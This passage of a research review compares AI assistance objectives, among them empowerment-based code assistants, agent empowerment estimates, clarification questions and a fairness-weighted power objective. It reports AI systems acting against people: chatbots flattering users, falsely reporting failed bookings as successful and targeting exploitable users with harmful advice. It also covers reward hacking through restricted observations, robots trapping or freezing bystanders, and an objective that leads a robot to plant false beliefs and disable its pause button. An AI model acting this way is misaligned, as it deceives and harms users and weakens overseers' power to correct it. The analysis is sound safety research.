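Empower did best in every row, though its lead of two percentage points in the fifth could be due to chance. Imitation was a weak baseline, since it did worse than no extra training in the last three rows. None of the comparisons included a programmer working alone, so they rank the assistants but don't show whether any of them helped.

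In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes working without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, not knowing which was which. One assistant used Empower and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78 per cent) said they would rather use Empower in practice (p = 0.015). Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

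| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions (p = 0.0002) but fewer of them in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. They also deleted fewer characters after accepting one (p = 0.012), but Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. The published results cover what people preferred and how they edited, but not how many solved the problem.

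The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 after a pilot test, which lets the combined probability fall to about 6 per cent. In the example above, the training stretch would have continued past "if" and made a choice for the programmer. The assistant people liked wrote less than its rival but didn't necessarily stop at every real choice.

### A model of the programmer's text

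Neither test included an assistant that estimated what the program was for, or one trained on a learned reward model. Empower beat imitation and untrained models, but AssistanceZero, which infers the plan of a house, also beat imitation. These results don't show whether inferring the goal works better than helping without inferring it.

Empower also depends on a model of people. The language model that computes the probabilities isn't given the programming problem, but the code typed so far can reveal the goal. After a line that defines a function called "is_prime", the next few lines are predictable because the name makes the function's purpose obvious. If the function is called "process", many continuations are plausible, so Empower will write only a short stretch of code. Empower therefore writes more when the goal is clear and less when it is ambiguous, much as a calibrated goal-inferring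 assistant would. The paper's prompt for its assistants also includes an instruction to infer what the human wants to write next.

Like other learned models, Empower is vulnerable to distribution shift. All the tests used contest problems, which are short and fairly uniform. Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code often differs in style and difficulty, so Empower may need a more robust model of what code is likely.

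### An agent's control over its own task

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner instead estimate how much an agent's own actions affect what happens later, and use this to judge how capable the agent is without scoring it on each task.

Song and colleagues tested four language models on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites. On three of its four kinds of site, agents with higher estimated empowerment earned more reward on average, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relation on the shopping site. They suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

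In a separate test of customer-service agents for a shop, the ranking reversed. All the models failed at least 93 per cent of the tasks. The smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted this variety as control.

Even where the correlation is strong, it concerns the agent's control, not the user's. In one test, estimated empowerment rose when an agent found an administrator's password and typed it in. The agent needed the password for its task, but an assistant that didn't need it would also gain control by logging in, without giving its user any more control. The study supports empowerment as a rough measure of an agent's ability, but doesn't test whether giving people more options helps them.

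### When approval stands in for the goal

Chatbots can instead learn from ratings. If a thumbs-up counts as evidence that an answer was good, a chatbot trained on many ratings learns a model of people's goals. Training this way can lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for this reason. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

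Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures users' approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at getting it.

Here one signal in a mixture failed, and OpenAI didn't conclude that it should stop estimating what users want. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which is closer to a structural proxy.

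A simulation had produced more extreme behaviour a few months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who would rate it highly for doing so.

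When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them, gave them harmful advice and behaved normally with everyone else. More data about individual users wouldn't solve this, because the chatbot already predicted their ratings well. Its goal model was misspecified because it treated approval as what people wanted.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to be easy to exploit.

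Later data from real users suggest that the problem depends on when people give their rating. Sharma and colleagues found that when users had acted against their own values or judgement, they rated the conversation well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done. Users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false.

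They also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Anthropic had trained it for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, and this made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. Choosing answers by these broader criteria was therefore safer than using raw ratings, but it didn't remove the problem.

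Sharma and colleagues suggest including empowerment explicitly when training such models. They use "empowerment" to mean that people have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, so an assistant can't measure it by counting options. Empower doesn't learn from ratings, but nobody has tested it on personal advice where flattery is a risk.

### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot can ask what the person wants, which the robot on the block grid could not do. Ellis and colleagues prefer to avoid interrupting the user with questions. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends partly on how easily the user could correct a wrong guess.

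Suppose a user asks for a summary, and the assistant is 70 per cent sure they want a short one. A question would take the user one minute to answer. If correcting a wrong summary also takes one minute, guessing takes 0.3 minutes of the user's time on average, so the assistant should guess. In general, if its guess is right with probability p, asking saves time only when

time to answer < (1 − p) × time to correct.

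Here asking is better only if a correction would take more than 3.3 minutes. If the assistant is about to email the summary to a client, it should ask first, because a mistake may be impossible to correct.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of comparison. It uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's effort, allowing for corrections the user might make anyway.

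In simulated cooking tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant relied more on corrections and asked less. When no corrections were possible, a rival that asked until it was sufficiently certain was similarly accurate but needed more questions. The assistant infers goals throughout, so its success shows how much goal inference can gain from better decisions about when to ask.

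*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked users more questions. It trained a model to ask about missing details, rewarding questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

For large jobs, though, asking can be essential. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 real freelance software jobs into tests with incomplete instructions. The agent could question a simulated client only before it started programming.

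| Model | Jobs passed without asking | After asking | With full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Some of the missing details, such as the required form of the output, were nearly impossible to guess. An assistant that kept the client's options open wouldn't have discovered them either. However, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that clarification would mainly help agents complete their tasks and do little to stop them breaking constraints.

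Most of these studies simulated the user, so they missed an effect that questions have on people. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had planted an error in two of every three of the assistant's answers, such as recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

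Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied, but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They also accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 61 per cent. The study doesn't show whether questions do more harm than good overall, because the researchers fixed the number of errors, and in practice an assistant that asks questions should make fewer.

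The false reassurance was strongest for the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 per cent of the faulty answers when the error was in one of those parts, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. The assistant had followed the preference they had just given, such as installing the lock themselves, but ignored the deadline. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an assistant that stops and leaves the choice to the user, as Empower is meant to, so it's unclear whether people check more carefully when they decide themselves.

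## How do goal-ignoring objectives fail?

In most of the robot tests so far, the assistant and the person it helped were alone. Homes and hospitals are more crowded, and an assistant that tries to give one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. To study this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds that each contain an assistant, a user (the assistant's principal) and a bystander.

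### One person's options at another's expense

The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and they don't compete because both can stand on the same goal at once. They can't walk through each other or through boxes, and only the assistant can move the boxes. The assistant doesn't know anyone's goal. Its only reward is the user's score on estimated empowerment or one of the study's three other measures of options.

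In the first example grid, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander needs to get out through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push the box into the hallway, which gave the user more room but trapped the bystander. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

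A small calculation shows why an assistant might do this. Suppose the retired man can reach eight squares, and a trolley occupies a ninth. If his robot pushes the trolley into the corridor, he can reach all nine, and his empowerment rises from 3 to 3.17 bits. The trolley now blocks the corridor, so his granddaughter can reach three squares instead of 12, and her empowerment falls from 3.58 to 1.58 bits. The robot is rewarded only for his empowerment, so it gains 0.17 bits of reward despite her loss.

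The assistant had different abilities in the other three example grids. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, it had no body and could move any box from a distance, and it still harmed the bystander. In the last grid, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on, although it wasn't rewarded for holding anyone back. Presumably, a bystander who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way. The harm was statistically significant in all four grids with all four measures.

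Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into place.

The 106 layouts don't show that the problem is common, because all 110 have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and therefore the same bottleneck. The assistant can't see the goals, so moving them affects it only by changing how people walk. Yang and colleagues designed the grids by hand and say that the harm requires a bottleneck. They also stopped training the two simulated people before the assistant started learning, so the bystander couldn't adapt as a real granddaughter would, by shouting for someone to move the trolley.

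The study didn't include an assistant that inferred the user's goal. Such an assistant could also ignore bystanders, for example by writing better phishing emails for its user. But it would have little reason to keep moving boxes once the user had a clear path, whereas an assistant rewarded for the number of options the user has would gain from every extra square the user could reach. A penalty on irreversible change might not have helped in the first grid, because the robot could always pull the box back.

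### Rewarding both people's empowerment

An obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment. In the trolley example, moving the trolley would lower the sum from 6.58 to 4.75 bits, so the robot would leave it where it is.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. Bystanders had significantly more empowerment and earned significantly more reward than under the original objective, while users earned significantly less. Most of the harm to bystanders disappeared, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many layouts improved. In the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts. In the appendix, it rose in 51 layouts (48 per cent), and the other 55 are classed as still disempowered. In those 55, the bystander's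 empowerment was only 0.59 per cent lower than with a random assistant, a difference that could be due to chance.

The user's lower reward isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the lost reward had come at the bystander's expense. In the first example grid, both people still did significantly better with joint empowerment than with a random assistant. The user may also depend on the bystander. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots, as saying that a patient won't use a device regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

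Joint empowerment gets harder with more people, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. Maximizing the plain sum of their empowerment can also benefit one person at another's expense. If two people have 3 bits of empowerment each, an assistant would raise the sum from 6 to 7 by giving one of them 6 bits and leaving the other with 1.

Someone must also decide whose empowerment counts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that changing one sign in its method would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment, and that someone could use such an assistant against political opponents.

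### Failures with only one person

Some goals require giving up options. A family that has a child has fewer choices of holiday, and signing a lease or selling a car also limits later choices. An assistant that maximises a person's options loses reward by helping with any of these, much as the lunar-lander copilot with too large a bonus hovered instead of landing. A longer horizon sometimes resolves the conflict. For example, a medical student has fewer free evenings now but more jobs to choose from in ten years. A longer horizon doesn't help a couple who simply want a child.

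Effective empowerment has the same problem, even though it accounts for what people actually do. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept a job abroad. If she is equally likely to accept or refuse, her decision carries 1 bit of information about where she will live. Once she is 99 per cent likely to accept, it carries only 0.08 bits. An assistant that could influence her would therefore get more reward by keeping her undecided.

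An assistant can also add options that the person can't use. A remote control with 100 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, gives its owner 6.6 bits of empowerment even if they can never find the button they want. Effective empowerment doesn't correct for this if the owner presses buttons at random, because each press still determines what happens.

Other options count only because the designer's description of states includes them, like the 1,000 wall colours on the control panel. Leaving colours out of the description would fix that case, but an assistant for a decorator would then not count a broken colour control as a loss.

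Finally, an assistant may be able to raise its score by changing what it observes. Myers and colleagues' method assumes that the person and the assistant observe the same state. They warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations could reward hack, or earn a high score without doing what the designers intended.

They give no example, but suppose the retired man turns on the heating whenever the thermometer reads below 18 degrees, which happens on half of all mornings. A robot that sees the thermometer can predict what he will do, so his action carries 0 bits of information about whether the radiator will be warm. If the robot turns its camera away from the thermometer and only checks the radiator later, the same action carries 1 bit, even though the man has no more control than before.

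### Counting goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham's objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is partly a response to problems like these. It counts the goals people could attain, allows for their mistakes and includes everyone the robot affects.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as every state with a cup of tea on the table. A person's capability for g in state s is

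C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise

C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. If nothing more can happen and the person hasn't attained the goal, C is 0. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they wanted it, reduced a little for delay. With γ at 0.99, a cup of tea that the man is certain to get in five steps has a capability of 0.95.

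Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ is greater than 1. The suggested value is 2, which means squaring each capability. The table shows some results for a man whose only possible goals are tea and coffee, ignoring delay.

| Situation | Tea | Coffee | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He can make either | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
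| He can only make tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A machine picks a drink at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Tea usually works, coffee less often | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.23 bits |
| Both work equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.17 bits |

Ordinary empowerment is 0 in both the second and third situations, because the man controls nothing in either. Squaring also rewards reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four possible outcomes in all. With squaring, the first choice scores 2 and the second scores 4 × ¼ = 1. Without squaring, both would score 2. The drawback is that, in the last two rows of the table, the measure gives a higher score to the situation that is worse for a man who wants coffee.

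To combine the power of several people, the robot calculates

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over the people and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has 1, it is only 0.96, so this robot wouldn't make the trade that joint empowerment favours.

*A Fair Objective* proves that with ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit of power can offset taking away someone's last bit. But gains to two others can, since P rises if one person loses the choice between two options while two others go from two options to five. In a hospital, ξ would need to be at least 5 to keep any gains to 31 others from offsetting one patient's loss.

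The robot also considers power at later times, weighting the near future more heavily. It chooses actions with better scores more often, but it doesn't always take the best one. This should limit the damage if the measure misses something important about power.

### What the objective fixes and what it needs

The objective deals best with options people can't use. Suppose a robot offers a menu where each option fulfils a different goal. The person is noisily rational with β = 2, so they are about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the results are as follows.

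| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 bits | 2.1 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 bits | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.6 bits | 0.5 |

The effective number of goals is the sum of the squared capabilities. It is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or six in this case. Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, although a longer menu, such as a longer list of videos, can be worse for the person.

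The objective only partly handles goals that require giving up options. Having a child is one of the family's possible goals, so a robot that always obstructed it would reduce the family's power. *A Fair Objective* expects the robot to ask for confirmation and then obey. In its example, a person who makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time orders one of two irreversible actions. If γ is 0.99, asking for confirmation once raises the capability for either goal from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking twice adds nothing. But this robot has committed beforehand to obeying a confirmed order. Without that commitment, it might still gain by stalling, because other goals remain attainable until it acts.

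The objective still needs a good model of how people would pursue each goal. One version in the paper mixes habits with noisily rational choices, and includes social norms and what people expect of each other. Errors in this model can be serious. If the robot in the menu example assumed β was 4 when it was 2, it would offer 54 options, and the person would find the right one only 12 per cent of the time. Goal inference depends on a similar model, but errors there can convince a robot that people want something they don't, whereas this robot would misjudge how much they can cope with.

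The objective doesn't prevent the robot from distorting its own view of the world. *A Fair Objective* warns that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, especially of how people behave. It also calls for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

It also creates new problems. The robot may give people false beliefs about each other when this helps them attain more goals. For example, it might tell each of three flatmates that the other two have already agreed to clean. It will usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press the button less than about one time in 11. A person who often wants to pause the robot probably has a good reason,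 but the objective treats each pause as a loss of power.

The experimental evidence is very thin. In a 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot's list of possible goals included every open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but a robot that only counted reachable squares would probably have learned the same thing. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the aversion to inequality. *A Fair Objective* announces a companion paper with methods for larger problems and empirical tests, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to be out.

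The objective could also serve as a limit on an assistant that infers goals. *A Fair Objective* suggests letting a robot pursue what its principal seems to want, but only through actions it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This might suit the trolley case, since the robot would still put the man's wishes first as long as it didn't shut his granddaughter in. In a forum comment, Heitzig describes a similar design where hard-coded software first removes actions that risk reducing human power, and learned components then help choose among the rest.

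Heitzig is sceptical of just telling a language model to pursue the objective. He gave a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6 written instructions to increase human empowerment but not to maximise it. The bot could discuss the idea very well, but it often told people it was trying to maximise empowerment, and Heitzig isn't convinced that it acts on its stated purpose.

### Does a list of possible goals bring back a goal model?

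The robot counts every goal on its list equally instead of estimating which one the person has, so its choices depend on how designers divide up the goals. Suppose it has time to repair either the front door or a window blind. If the list has one goal for being outdoors and ten for different positions of the blind, the robot repairs the blind because that makes more goals attainable. If the list instead divides being outdoors into 20 places the person could walk to, the robot repairs the door.

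*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a poor list of goals can distort the measure and that someone could manipulate it. It considers treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The measure then depends on how states are described, and the panel with 1,000 wall colours scores highest again. It also suggests deriving the list from language models, which have learned what people tend to want. That is more sensible, but it is a model of the population's goals and could leave out unusual ones.

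Leaving a goal off the list may do less harm here than in goal inference. If the man wants a hot-water bottle and the list contains only tea and coffee, a robot that keeps both drinks attainable will at least leave the kettle where he can reach it. This works only when the missing goal needs the same things as the goals on the list.

The paper also proposes an intermediate method, in which the robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it learns. Suppose the robot can set out both drinks, which gives the man an 80 per cent chance of getting the one he wants, or make tea, which guarantees tea but rules out coffee. Setting out both scores 0.8², or 0.64, and making tea scores the robot's weight on tea. With equal weights that is 0.5, so the robot sets out both. Once the weight on tea passes 0.64, it makes tea.

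The original objective is the special case in which the weights are equal and never change. In that sense, choosing the list brings back a goal model, but one that learns nothing about the individual. A robot with fixed weights might still set out both tea and coffee for a man who has made himself tea every morning for a year. But no number of misleading mornings could make it certain that he wants coffee.
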